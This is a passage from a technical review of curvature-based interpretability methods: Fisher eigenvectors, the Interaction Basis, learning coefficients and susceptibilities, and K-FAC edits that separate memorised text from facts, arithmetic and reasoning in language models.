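To see what overlap does, take a network with two mechanisms. On some inputs the gradient is u, and on the rest it is v. Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.2, so they are about 78 degrees apart. If the network uses them equally often, the Fisher matrix is

F = ½(uuᵀ + vvᵀ).

The dot products of u + v with u and v are both 1.2, so multiplying the matrix by u + v gives 0.6(u + v). The dot products of u − v with u and v are 0.8 and −0.8, so multiplying the matrix by u − v gives 0.4(u − v). The eigenvectors are therefore u + v and u − v, with eigenvalues 0.6 and 0.4, and both mix the two mechanisms equally. A step along u − v raises the output on inputs that use u and lowers it by the same amount on inputs that use v. The selectivity score of u − v is 0.5 for either mechanism.

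Reducing the overlap between u and v doesn't stop the eigenvectors from mixing them, as long as the two are used equally. With a dot product of 0.001, the eigenvectors are still u + v and u − v, with eigenvalues of 0.5005 and 0.4995.

Unequal use does help. Suppose the network uses u on 90% of inputs and v on 10%. In coordinates where u = (1, 0) and v = (0.2, 0.98),

F = 0.9uuᵀ + 0.1vvᵀ ≈ [[0.904, 0.020], [0.020, 0.096]].

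The first eigenvector now lies about 1.4 degrees from u. The second must be perpendicular to the first, so it lies about 13 degrees from v. A step along the second changes the output on v's inputs about forty times as much as on u's, giving a selectivity score of 0.98. Eigenvectors can therefore approximate mechanisms well when the overlap between the mechanisms is small compared with the difference in how often the network uses them. A large network with many mechanisms probably uses many of them about equally often, and its eigenvectors would mix those.

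Eigenvectors do worse when there are more mechanisms than dimensions, because the mechanisms can't all be perpendicular. For example, suppose three mechanisms lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and the network uses them on 50%, 30% and 20% of inputs. The first of the two eigenvectors lies about 10 degrees from the most common mechanism. The second lies about 20 degrees from the rarest and 40 degrees from the middle one, so ranking by eigenvalue doesn't recover the order of how often the mechanisms are used.

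In all of these cases, the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span the same space as the mechanisms. An eigenspace can therefore match a set of features perfectly even when none of its eigenvectors matches any of them, as happened with Lin's waves. A high score for a whole space is evidence about where the mechanisms lie, but finding them within that space requires further information.

The Fisher matrix itself lacks that information. Suppose a different network has two perpendicular mechanisms, one along u + v that it uses on 60% of inputs and one along u − v that it uses on 40%. Its Fisher matrix is identical to the one for equal use of u and v, so rotating or sorting the eigenvectors cannot distinguish the two networks. The gradients on individual inputs can, because every gradient is u or v in the network that uses those directions, and none is in the other. L3D, a method that looks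 for sparse directions in loss gradients, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* both use such differences between inputs, and researchers have tested both on toy models.

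## Flat directions: what parameter changes without effect reveal about a network

No matter how the stiff eigenvectors mix a network's mechanisms, the directions with eigenvalue zero have a clear meaning. Small steps along them leave the predictions almost unchanged, whatever units are used for the weights. Most analyses discard these directions, but Bushnaq and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, start from them. They work out which changes to the weights have no effect, then look for a description of the network that stays the same under those changes.

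They measure the effect of a parameter change with the behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of the changed and original networks. The ordinary loss would be less suitable, because two networks can make the same average error while giving different answers. The behavioural loss is also zero at the trained weights by definition, so those weights are always a minimum, even if training stopped early.

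### Three sources of free weights

Each weight's gradient is the activation entering the weight times a signal from the later layers, as in Yang and colleagues' bound. These signals are the derivatives of the output with respect to the neurons' inputs, and a table of them is called a Jacobian. If a layer's activations or Jacobians are linearly dependent, its weight gradients are too, and the Hessian has zero eigenvalues.

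Take two neurons where the activation of the second is twice that of the first on every training input, so f₂ = 2f₁. A neuron in the next layer with weights w₁ and w₂ receives

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ = (w₁ + 2w₂)f₁.

When f₂ is twice f₁ on every training input, raising w₁ by 2 and lowering w₂ by 1 leaves the sum w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ unchanged. Every neuron in the next layer has its own pair of weights, so a next layer of 50 neurons has 50 such flat directions. They are flat only on the training data. On a new input with f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 3, the same change lowers the sum by 1. Bushnaq and colleagues expect weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, to limit this effect because it pushes the unused combination of weights towards zero.

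As an example of dependent Jacobians, suppose two ReLU neurons receive u₁x and u₂x, both are active on every training input, and the later layers use only the sum of their activations. On these inputs, the output depends on u₁ and u₂ only through (u₁ + u₂)x, so raising u₁ and lowering u₂ by the same small amount does not change the output.

ReLU neurons that are always active on the same inputs allow another kind of change. Call their activations f₁ and f₂ and their output weights v₁ and v₂. One can alter the input weights of the first neuron so that its activation becomes f₁ + cf₂, for any positive c, and compensate by changing v₂ to v₂ − cv₁:

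v₁(f₁ + cf₂) + (v₂ − cv₁)f₂ = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂.

If f₁ measures how red an object is and f₂ measures how round it is, a second network whose first neuron measures redness plus roundness can compute the same function on the training data. Someone who interpreted only the first neuron would reach a different answer for each network. Bushnaq and colleagues call such neurons synchronised, and ReLU rescaling is the special case of a neuron synchronised with itself. Attention heads with identical attention patterns can be mixed in the same way.

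Weights that can change without effect carry no information about what the network computes, but a researcher can't tell them from the rest by reading them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore expect a description without this freedom to be easier to interpret. They prove only that, for every degree of freedom that comes from dependent activations or synchronised neurons, the network can be rewritten so that at least one pair of variables in neighbouring layers no longer interacts. When f₂ = 2f₁, for example, replacing w₁ with w₁ + 2w₂ and setting w₂ to zero disconnects the second neuron. The first could be disconnected instead, so the result shows that one neuron is redundant but not which of the two to interpret.

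### The Interaction Basis

The Interaction Basis is their practical method for removing the freedom that comes from dependent activations and Jacobians. It rests on two strong assumptions: that the activations and Jacobians of a layer are statistically independent, and that each Hessian eigenvector lies mostly within one layer. For each layer, the steps are:

1. Record the activations f on the dataset and compute the matrix G, the average of ffᵀ.
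2. Find the eigenvectors of G. Drop those with eigenvalue zero, and rescale the others so that the activation along each has an average square of 1.
3. In these new coordinates, compute the matrix M. For each output of the network, take its gradient g with respect to the layer's activations and average ggᵀ over the data, then add up the results.
4. Rotate the coordinates to the eigenvectors of M. Drop those with eigenvalue zero, since they don't affect the output, and rescale the rest using their eigenvalues.

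The first two steps amount to PCA without subtracting the mean. The last two change the result when a layer contains something the network doesn't use. Suppose two neurons f₁ and f₂ each have an average square of 1, the average of their product is 0.99, and the network's only output is f₁. PCA gives the directions f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, which both mix the useful neuron with the useless one. In the rescaled coordinates z₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/1.995 and z₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/0.141, the output is 0.9975z₁ + 0.0707z₂. Its gradient, (0.9975, 0.0707), is the only eigenvector of M with a nonzero eigenvalue, so the method keeps one feature, f₁.

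The advantage disappears if the network has two outputs, f₁ and f₂. M is then [[1.99, 0], [0, 0.01]], its eigenvectors are the coordinate axes, and the method again returns f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. Each output uses a single neuron, but both features mix the two neurons. The Interaction Basis removes what the network doesn't use, but it can still mix the mechanisms the network does use, as the Fisher eigenvectors did.

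The method answers part of the objection from coordinates. Unless M has repeated eigenvalues, multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and undoing the change in the next layer's weights leaves the resulting basis the same up to signs. The method produces directions in activation space, although the argument for them began with directions in weight space.

### Tests against principal components

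In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a variant that uses gradients with respect to the next layer's features instead of the final output. This takes less computation and gave similar results. They then drew a graph with the features as nodes, measured how strongly each feature influences those in the next layer, and deleted the weakest connections as long as the network still performed well. Fewer remaining connections mean sparser interactions. They used ordinary principal components as the baseline.

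They trained five small transformers on addition modulo 113. The new basis was better than principal components at leaving out directions that the networks don't use. In the layer between attention and MLP, they counted about 14 apparently irrelevant features among the principal components of the five networks, and 3 in the new basis. The new basis needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three. Its features were hardly easier to interpret. Among the top ten in each layer, 74 features in the new basis and 68 principal components got over 90% of their variance from a single wave, but when one of the five networks is excluded, the principal components lead by 63 to 61.

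The best results came from the image classifiers, five networks with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10 to accuracies of 46.6 to 48.4%. The new basis needed fewer connections than principal components in every layer of every network, and in one network 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough. It also isolated a single direction per layer that separates animals from vehicles, which PCA spread over several directions. Given a random animal and a random vehicle, the direction in the final layer ranks them correctly 93.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the full network.

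The animal–vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance along this direction. To check whether the rest was noise, Bushnaq and colleagues set the activation along the direction to its average for animals or for vehicles, according to the true label, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement is expected because the true label gives the network part of the answer, but the result still shows that the later layers use the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

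The gains mostly vanished in language models. In a middle layer of GPT-2 small, a token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variance in the first four directions. A random sample of the other directions was mostly uninterpretable. One of the better ones responded most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names such as "Tupperware", but also to text that fits neither description. The principal components looked much the same. In both bases, one could delete 80 to 95% of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis had only a small, noisy advantage. The advantage was more consistent in a model with one million parameters trained on children's stories. Bushnaq and colleagues judged that even increasing the share of connections that could be deleted from 80% to 90% in GPT-2 small would not be enough for their purposes.

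They suspect that the method fails on language models because it can't find more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, and so can't capture superposition. In their subjective judgement, features from sparse autoencoders are easier to interpret.

### Where the Hessian vanishes but the loss is not flat

Both versions of the basis look for zero eigenvalues, but a zero eigenvalue doesn't guarantee that the loss stays the same along a direction. Consider a network with two weights in a row, y = abx, whose correct output is always 0. If x has an average square of 1, the loss is

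L = (ab)².

The second derivatives of the loss a²b² are 2b², 2a² and 4ab, which are all zero at a = b = 0, so every direction is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero. Changing only a or only b keeps the loss at zero, but raising both by 0.5 gives a loss of 0.0625. A step of length t along the diagonal raises the loss by t⁴/4. The Hessian is zero along the diagonal as well as the axes because this growth appears only in the fourth derivatives.

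Changing one weight also affects whether the other is free. Once a is 1, the loss is b², so b is no longer free. The settings with zero loss form a cross, which is one-dimensional even though two directions appear free at its centre. Bushnaq and colleagues call such directions interacting. They argue that free directions in separate modules of a network can't interact in this way, so a modular network should have more freedom in total, and training should favour it. They hold the connections between modules fixed in this argument, and concede that a loss landscape might contain many more solutions that aren't modular.

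Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, deals with cases like the cross by measuring volume instead of curvature. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of parameter space where the loss is less than ε above its minimum. The learning coefficient is

λ = lim (ε → 0) of ε · d/dε log V(ε),

which is the slope of log V against log ε. If λ = 1, making ε 100 times smaller makes the volume 100 times smaller. If λ = 1/2, the volume becomes only 10 times smaller. For three losses on the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the areas are:

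| Loss | Area with loss below 0.0001 | Area with loss below 0.000001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 0.00031 | 0.0000031 | 1 |
| a² | 0.040 | 0.0040 | 1/2 |
| (ab)² | 0.224 | 0.032 | 1/2 |

The exact area for the cross is 4√ε(1 − ½ log ε). Because of the logarithm, the area shrinks by a factor of 7 here instead of 10. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) gives the general form, in which V(ε) behaves like ε^λ(−log ε)^(m−1), where m is a whole number (2 for the cross).

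When every parameter either contributes a squared term or has no effect, the number of parameters that have an effect equals the rank of the Hessian (its number of nonzero eigenvalues), and λ is half that number. Doubling λ therefore gives an effective parameter count. For the cross, this count is 1 both at the centre and on the arms, while the rank of the Hessian is 0 at the centre and 1 on the arms. Watanabe showed that 2λ should replace the number of parameters in a standard formula for choosing between statistical models.

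A loss can have many minima, so Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced a version of the learning coefficient that depends only on the volume of low-loss parameters near one trained network. They present it as a measure of how complex the network is.

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the limit ε → 0 is too strict for interpretability, since a network trained for a finite time contains some noise. For example, if a single weight has loss 0.01w² + w⁴, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. When the loss is well below this level, the squared term dominates and the slope is 1/2, but well above it the slope is 1/4. The effective parameter count therefore depends on how large a change in behaviour one ignores. They consider the choice of cutoff an open problem and suggest the variation between networks trained from different seeds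 as one option. The cutoff also affects what a researcher would discard, since directions of low but nonzero curvature can hold memorised text.

### Reading a network through changes in its data

The local learning coefficient measures how much freedom the weights have, but it is a single number and doesn't show which directions are free. To use it for interpretability, researchers have to split the network into parts or compare the coefficient across datasets. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) do both. They measure how a part of the network would respond to a slight change in the training data, such as the addition of more legal text, and call this response a susceptibility.

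For an attention head C and a token y that follows a context x, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L),

where φ_C is the rise in the average loss L when only the head's weights move, ℓ_xy is the loss on that token, and Cov is the covariance over many small random changes to the weights. To generate these changes, Baker and colleagues run training steps with added noise and a pull back towards the trained weights, so changes that raise the loss a lot are rare. Suppose four such changes raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the loss on one token rises by 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 more than the average. The covariance is 0.0125, so χ = −0.0125. Damage to the head hurts this token more than most, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this expression. They read a positive value (after subtracting each head's mean) as suppression, meaning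 that the head works against the token.

The units here are whole attention heads, each a fixed block of weights that the researcher chooses in advance. Directions inside a head contribute to its susceptibility χ only through a sum. If the loss is quadratic near the trained weights, the term for each stiff eigenvector in the head is the curvature of the token's loss divided by the curvature of the average loss, minus 1, and χ is proportional to the negative of the sum. In a head with two stiff directions, a token with curvature ratios 2 and 0 and a token with ratios 0 and 2 both have χ = 0, although they depend on different directions. A susceptibility can therefore suggest that a head matters for a token without identifying which combination of its weights is responsible.

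Baker and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. They put the susceptibilities in a matrix with one row per token and one column per head, and applied PCA to each layer. The first component explained 95% of the variance in one layer and 99% in the other. It was similar for all heads and separated the starts of words from their ends.

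The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it was more informative. It had positive values for every head in the induction circuit and negative values for all the others. This circuit is a group of five heads that completes repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Random signs would match the circuit this well in both layers about once in 16,000 attempts. The circuit also appeared in all four networks trained from different seeds, which makes this one of the more stable results for any method discussed so far. But earlier work had already identified the circuit, so the test shows that the method can recover a known structure. The third component matched the heads known to close brackets, though less clearly.

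There is less support for reading the signs of susceptibilities as expression and suppression. Susceptibilities hardly correlate with the change in loss from removing a head. Baker and colleagues take this to mean that susceptibilities measure something new, but it also means that removal experiments don't confirm the interpretation. They say the method's main limitation is the quality of the random sampling.

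Later work looks for groups of tokens with similar responses. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) gives each token in its context a list of 16 susceptibilities, one per head of a 3-million-parameter model, and maps these lists in a few dimensions. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, did the same for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model. They first removed the variation common to all tokens, then searched for sets of tokens with many close neighbours inside the set and few outside it. They found 510 clusters, which they describe as interpretable. Some contain different tokens with a shared role, such as "thus" and "therefore". Others separate uses of the same token, such as a full stop as a decimal point or at the end of a sentence, and an asterisk for multiplication or for formatting.

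Half of these clusters match a feature from sparse autoencoders, and the clusters remain coherent when Gordon and colleagues measure the same tokens in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Both results make it unlikely that the clusters are accidents of one small model. But the autoencoders belong to a different model, Pythia-70M, so the match may reflect patterns in the text that any language model would learn. This is consistent with the theory behind the method, in which each token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to patterns in the data, with weights that depend only on the data.

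Other work moves further from parameter directions. *Patterning* (2026) uses the table of susceptibilities to relate shifts in the training data to changes in a model's structure. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) always measures the loss on some dataset, so its susceptibilities describe how one set of data affects performance on another and need not refer to any particular part of the network.

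## Language models split by curvature: memorised text, facts, arithmetic and reasoning

Language models can recite long passages of their training text. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce almost all of the first Harry Potter book from its opening words, according to Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found that such recitation depends on directions in the weights with low but nonzero curvature. Deleting these directions from a language model removed most recitation and damaged arithmetic and factual recall, but left logical reasoning almost intact.

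### Sharp on one example, flat on average

This appears to contradict earlier work that linked memorisation to high curvature, but that work examined how the loss changes with the pixels of an image, whereas Merullo and colleagues change the weights. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy proposed measuring how far a network has memorised an image by how sharply the loss curves around it. If a network has only memorised an example, a small change to that example can make the loss jump. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that in image generators this measure can show that a model has started to memorise, but not how many copies of a particular image the training data contained.

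Averaging over many examples resolves the contradiction. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 examples, each through its own direction in weight space. Moving along one of these directions changes the loss only on its own example, where the curvature is 100, so the average curvature is 0.1. Suppose the examples also share a mechanism whose direction has a curvature of 1 on each of them, and so 1 on average. The memorised direction is then 100 times as sharp as the shared one on its own example, but only a tenth as sharp on average.

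Averaging over examples dilutes the sharp directions of each one, so a direction that has low average curvature can still hold very specific content. Merullo and colleagues write that these sharp directions largely cancel, but "dilute" is more accurate because no example can contribute negative curvature to the Fisher matrix.

### K-FAC: curvature from two smaller matrices

A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, so its Fisher matrix has 1.6 × 10¹⁵ entries. Merullo and colleagues avoid storing it by using Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, which Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training.

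Let a be the list of activations entering a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the log probability with respect to the numbers leaving it. The derivative with respect to the weight in row i and column j is gᵢaⱼ. The Fisher entry for that weight and the one in row k and column m is therefore the average of gᵢaⱼgₖaₘ. K-FAC replaces this with the average of gᵢgₖ times the average of aⱼaₘ. In matrix form,

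F ≈ G ⊗ A,

where G is the average of ggᵀ, A is the average of aaᵀ, and ⊗ (the Kronecker product) means multiplying every entry of G by every entry of A. In the example above, G and A together have only 116 million entries.

If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, then the matrix uvᵀ is an eigenvector of G ⊗ A with eigenvalue λμ. This matrix has rank one and the same shape as W. It turns an input along v into an output along u, and gives zero for any input perpendicular to v. W is a weighted sum of these matrices, one for each pair of eigenvectors u and v.

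K-FAC assumes that layers are independent of one another, and that the activations a entering a layer are independent of the gradients g at its output (*AI Engram*, 2026). The second assumption matters for interpretability. Suppose half the inputs have a = (1, 0) and g = (1, 0), and the other half have a = (0, 1) and g = (0, 1). The true curvature is 1/2 for each of the two pairs of activation and gradient directions that occur together, and 0 for the two that never do. K-FAC gives all four pairs a curvature of 1/4, so it can't distinguish what the network uses from what it doesn't. *Steering by Influence* (2026) says that activations and gradients aren't independent in practice, and describes a refinement, EK-FAC, that corrects for this.

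The K-FAC approximation can still be good enough for some purposes. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, then taught it to classify clothing using only updates in low-curvature directions. K-FAC gave roughly the same trade-off between accuracy on digits and accuracy on clothing as the exact Gauss–Newton matrix.

### Deleting the low-curvature part

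Merullo and colleagues' main model was OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data anyone can inspect. It has 32 layers, and the edit changes two of the three MLP matrices (called "up" and "gate") in layers 23, 24 and 25. For each matrix, the steps are:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of text similar to its training data, and record a and g. The answers used to compute g come from the model's own predictions, as the true Fisher matrix requires.
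2. Compute G and A and find their eigenvectors.
3. For every pair, compute the coefficient Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ, which is the amount of the piece uᵢvⱼᵀ in W.
4. Rank the pairs by λᵢμⱼ and keep the highest until their sum reaches 60% of the total over all pairs.
5. Set the other coefficients to zero and add the remaining pieces back together to get the new W.

For example, if G has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and A has eigenvalues 9 and 1, the four products are 36, 9, 4 and 1, which sum to 50. The first is already 72% of the total, so the edit keeps only that piece and deletes the other three.

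The edit ranks pieces by curvature alone, without using their coefficients. Deleting a piece means taking a step of length |C| along it, which by the quadratic formula raises the average loss by about ½λμC². Deleting a piece with curvature 36 and coefficient 0.1 would raise the loss by about 0.18, and deleting one with curvature 1 and coefficient 5 would raise it by about 12.5, but the edit deletes the second piece first because its curvature is lower. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an independent project to reproduce the results on the 1B model, proposes ranking by λμC² instead. It lists the original paper's numbers as targets and has not posted any results.

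To measure recitation, Merullo and colleagues gave the model 64 tokens from a training document and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They collected 1,000 passages that the unedited model could recite, used half to choose the settings and tested on the rest. In a second test, the model had to produce the last 8 tokens of each of 512 historical quotations, none of which were used to choose the settings.

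They compared the edit with two alternatives. BalancedSubnet (BSN) is trained on examples of the text to forget, and learns which individual MLP weights to switch off. The other deletes the singular vectors of W with the smallest singular values. This method also splits W into rank-one pieces, but it ranks them by their contribution to the size of W and needs no data. The last column of the table gives perplexity on ordinary text, which measures prediction error, so lower is better.

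| Model and method | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B, singular vectors | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 7B, BSN | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B, singular vectors | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
| 1B, BSN | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |

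The K-FAC edit clearly generalises better than BSN to text that neither method had seen, but it raises perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the loss rose by 0.18. The edit also changes the 7B model's ranking of likely next tokens more than BSN does.

The edit does not erase all memorised text. The edited 7B model still continues the preamble to the US Constitution correctly, although it no longer produces the line that follows "Double, double toil and trouble". When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. They do not claim to have fully removed any memory, and they expect that memorised text could return with further training.

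### Facts, sums and logic

Merullo and colleagues then ran the edited 7B model on standard benchmarks and compared its scores with those of the original:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The best-controlled comparison uses trivia questions with and without a relevant Wikipedia page. The edit lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 64.8% without the page, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% with it. The edit therefore damaged the model's store of facts much more than its ability to find an answer in a text.

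In mathematics, the damage seems to affect calculation in particular. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and edited models correctly calculate 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then write the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model gets the correct total of 260, but the edited one gets 220.

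The detailed scores separate reasoning from calculation less cleanly. In a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the edited model kept only 63% of its score on counting objects and 40% on multi-step arithmetic. On true-or-false expressions it improved from 76.4% to 81.2%, a gain of 12 questions out of 250. Merullo and colleagues' example of this improvement is poor evidence of better reasoning. The edited model groups the expression "False or not (True) and False" in the wrong order and wrongly evaluates "False or not (True)" as true. It still reaches the correct answer because, under its grouping, the final "and False" makes the whole expression false whatever comes before.

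These results suggest that low average curvature is a sign of rare use more than of memorisation. Accuracy changed by only a few points on common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive. A general procedure for addition would also have low average curvature if only a small share of the text needed it. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model has memorised sums or calculates them with precise, narrowly used machinery. One could test this by computing G and A on mathematical text. Addition machinery would be in constant use there, so curvature along its directions should rise, while a direction for one memorised sum should stay nearly flat.

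Deleting the low-curvature part affects recitation of memorised text most, but also affects factual recall and arithmetic, so the part fails the selectivity test as a unit for memorised text.

### Mislabelled images

The evidence that memorised and general content are separate is stronger in image classifiers, because experimenters can choose what the network must memorise. Merullo and colleagues trained vision transformers on photographs in 1,000 classes and gave 10% of the training images random labels. No general rule predicts a random label, so the network can fit it only by memorising the image.

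They edited the first and last of the 12 layers, keeping 75% of the total curvature. The network then gave the memorised label for 3.5% of the mislabelled images, down from 81.6%. It gave the true label, which it had never seen for those images, for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The edited network mostly gave true labels, whereas damage alone would have produced arbitrary ones. The original network therefore already had a general way to recognise these images, which memorisation had been overriding.

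Deleting small singular vectors removed just as many memorised labels but recovered fewer true ones (58.9%) and hardly improved accuracy on new images (67.8%).

### What curvature adds, and which directions have meaning

On the 7B language model, singular vectors did almost as well as K-FAC, with a difference of about two training passages out of 500 and seven quotations out of 512. Curvature helps mainly with the quotations on the 1B model and in the vision transformers. Merullo and colleagues suggest that singular vectors work because W is most sensitive to the main directions in its inputs, so its top singular vectors roughly match the top eigenvectors of A, but they did not test this directly. Their detailed benchmark tables leave out the singular-vector edit, so we can't tell from them whether the range of effects from logic to arithmetic is specific to curvature.

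The method also needs some labels. Computing the curvature statistics doesn't require examples of memorised text, but the search for the best layers and the best fraction to keep used them, as both the paper and Goodfire acknowledge. Someone without such examples wouldn't know to edit layers 23 to 25. The quotations are still a fair test because they weren't used in that search.

The more serious limitation is that the evidence covers wide bands of the spectrum, not individual parameter directions. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, activations along the half of the eigenvectors with the lowest curvature are on average 23.1% larger for memorised text than for other text. Along the tenth with the highest curvature, they are 26% larger for other text. The difference changes monotonically across the bands in between, which it did not do for singular vectors. But these measurements use only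 the eigenvectors of A, which are directions in activation space, not parameter space.

Merullo and colleagues used similar measurements to predict which tasks the edit would harm. In the edited layers, memorised text produces about 1.6 times as much activation along the bottom band as science questions with the relevant fact supplied. The edit barely affected performance on those questions. Simple sums activate the bottom band more than ordinary text does. The experiments don't test whether any single piece uvᵀ has a theme, and one piece could mix hundreds of unrelated passages. Near the bottom of the spectrum, many eigenvalues are almost equal, so individual eigenvectors there are probably arbitrary mixtures, like those in Lin's groups of waves. Merullo and colleagues also warn that the smallest eigenvalues may contain numerical errors.

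### Exact Fisher matrices in smaller networks

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the main claim without K-FAC. They trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 and computed the exact Fisher matrix of each layer. In one experiment they added 500 images of random noise with random labels, and in another they changed 10% of the real labels. They then kept only the part of a layer's weights that lay along the top k eigenvectors of its Fisher matrix.

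The results depended on the layer. With about 45 eigenvectors in the first layer, the network classified real images with nearly its best accuracy but got under 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as the number of eigenvectors, k, increased, so no value of k separated them.

One test of the averaging explanation measured how many images contribute to each eigenvector. If image i contributes curvature cᵢ, the measure is (Σcᵢ)²/(nΣcᵢ²) for n images. It equals 1 when all images contribute equally and 1/n when only one contributes. In the first layer of the network with noise images, the value fell about tenfold from the top of the spectrum to the bottom. Real images dominated the top eigenvectors and noise images the bottom ones, as the explanation predicts. With changed labels, however, correctly and incorrectly labelled images contributed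 in the same ratio throughout the spectrum. The explanation therefore fits images that look unlike the rest of the data better than it fits ordinary images with wrong labels.

The result also depended on the data used to compute the Fisher matrix. For the whole network, with each layer treated separately, the top eigenvectors favoured correct labels over memorised ones only when the matrix came from correctly labelled images. With a sample of the full training set, this separation disappeared, although some single layers still showed it. The Fisher matrix doesn't use the dataset's labels, but a network that has memorised a wrong label also predicts it, so the memorisation still affects the gradients. A researcher who doesn't know which labels are wrong may therefore miss the separation.

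Bernstein and colleagues found the same pattern in a small three-block transformer that has to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. Late in training, it memorises the rules in its training set and gets worse at new ones. Keeping only the top eigenvectors in the second block's MLP recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules. Doing the same in any other part of the network made performance worse.

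They also give a linear model that shows when the method should fail. Each input has r informative features and d random "barcode" features with variance 1. Some labels are wrong, and with n training examples the fit uses chance patterns in the barcodes to memorise them. Removing the barcode weights afterwards lowers the expected error by

(variance of the label noise) × d/(n − r − d − 1).

For n = 100, r = 10 and d = 39, the reduction is 0.78 times the noise variance. For n = 1,000, it is only 0.04 times, because chance patterns weaken with more data. But an informative feature is hard to distinguish from the barcodes if its variance is below 1 + √(d/(n − r)), which is 1.66 when n = 100. Deleting low-curvature directions then removes real information along with the memorised noise. Arithmetic in a language model may be such a feature, with an average signal too weak to stand out.

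### Free space or storage?

Other researchers treat the same low-curvature directions as empty. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes directions with eigenvalues near zero as unused by the model and therefore free for new content. Ikram and colleagues used low-curvature directions to add 3,000 facts to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model then answered 80.5% of questions about those facts correctly. Its score on a broad test of knowledge stayed at 69.5%, and its score on word problems rose from 73.5% to 76.0%.

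The size of the change helps reconcile the two views. For the earlier piece with curvature 1 and coefficient 5, changing the coefficient by 0.1 raises the average loss by 0.005, while deleting the piece raises it by 12.5. A direction can therefore have room for small additions and still hold content that deletion would destroy. Average scores can also hide the loss of content that few questions require.

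Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, provide some evidence that low-curvature directions store facts. They trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics while confining the changes to a low-curvature space found with K-FAC. Its accuracy on trivia questions still fell from 64.4% to 58.7%, though it fell further with ordinary training (to 44.9%) and with Ikram and colleagues' method (to 51.0%). The drop doesn't prove that the facts were stored in those directions, because it might also have come from steps too large for the quadratic approximation to hold.

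Xiao and colleagues' experiments on deliberate forgetting are more direct. They took a language model that had learned invented biographies of authors and trained it to forget some of them using only low-curvature directions. The probability it gave to the forgotten answers fell from 99.0% to 6.3%, while its score on everything else stayed about the same. In a smaller model, the same number of high-curvature or random directions produced weaker forgetting than low-curvature ones and, at the largest learning rate, damaged the model's other abilities. The original edit lacked this control with random directions. However, a model can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it.

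## Fisher matrices of single examples: factors behind a language model's predictions

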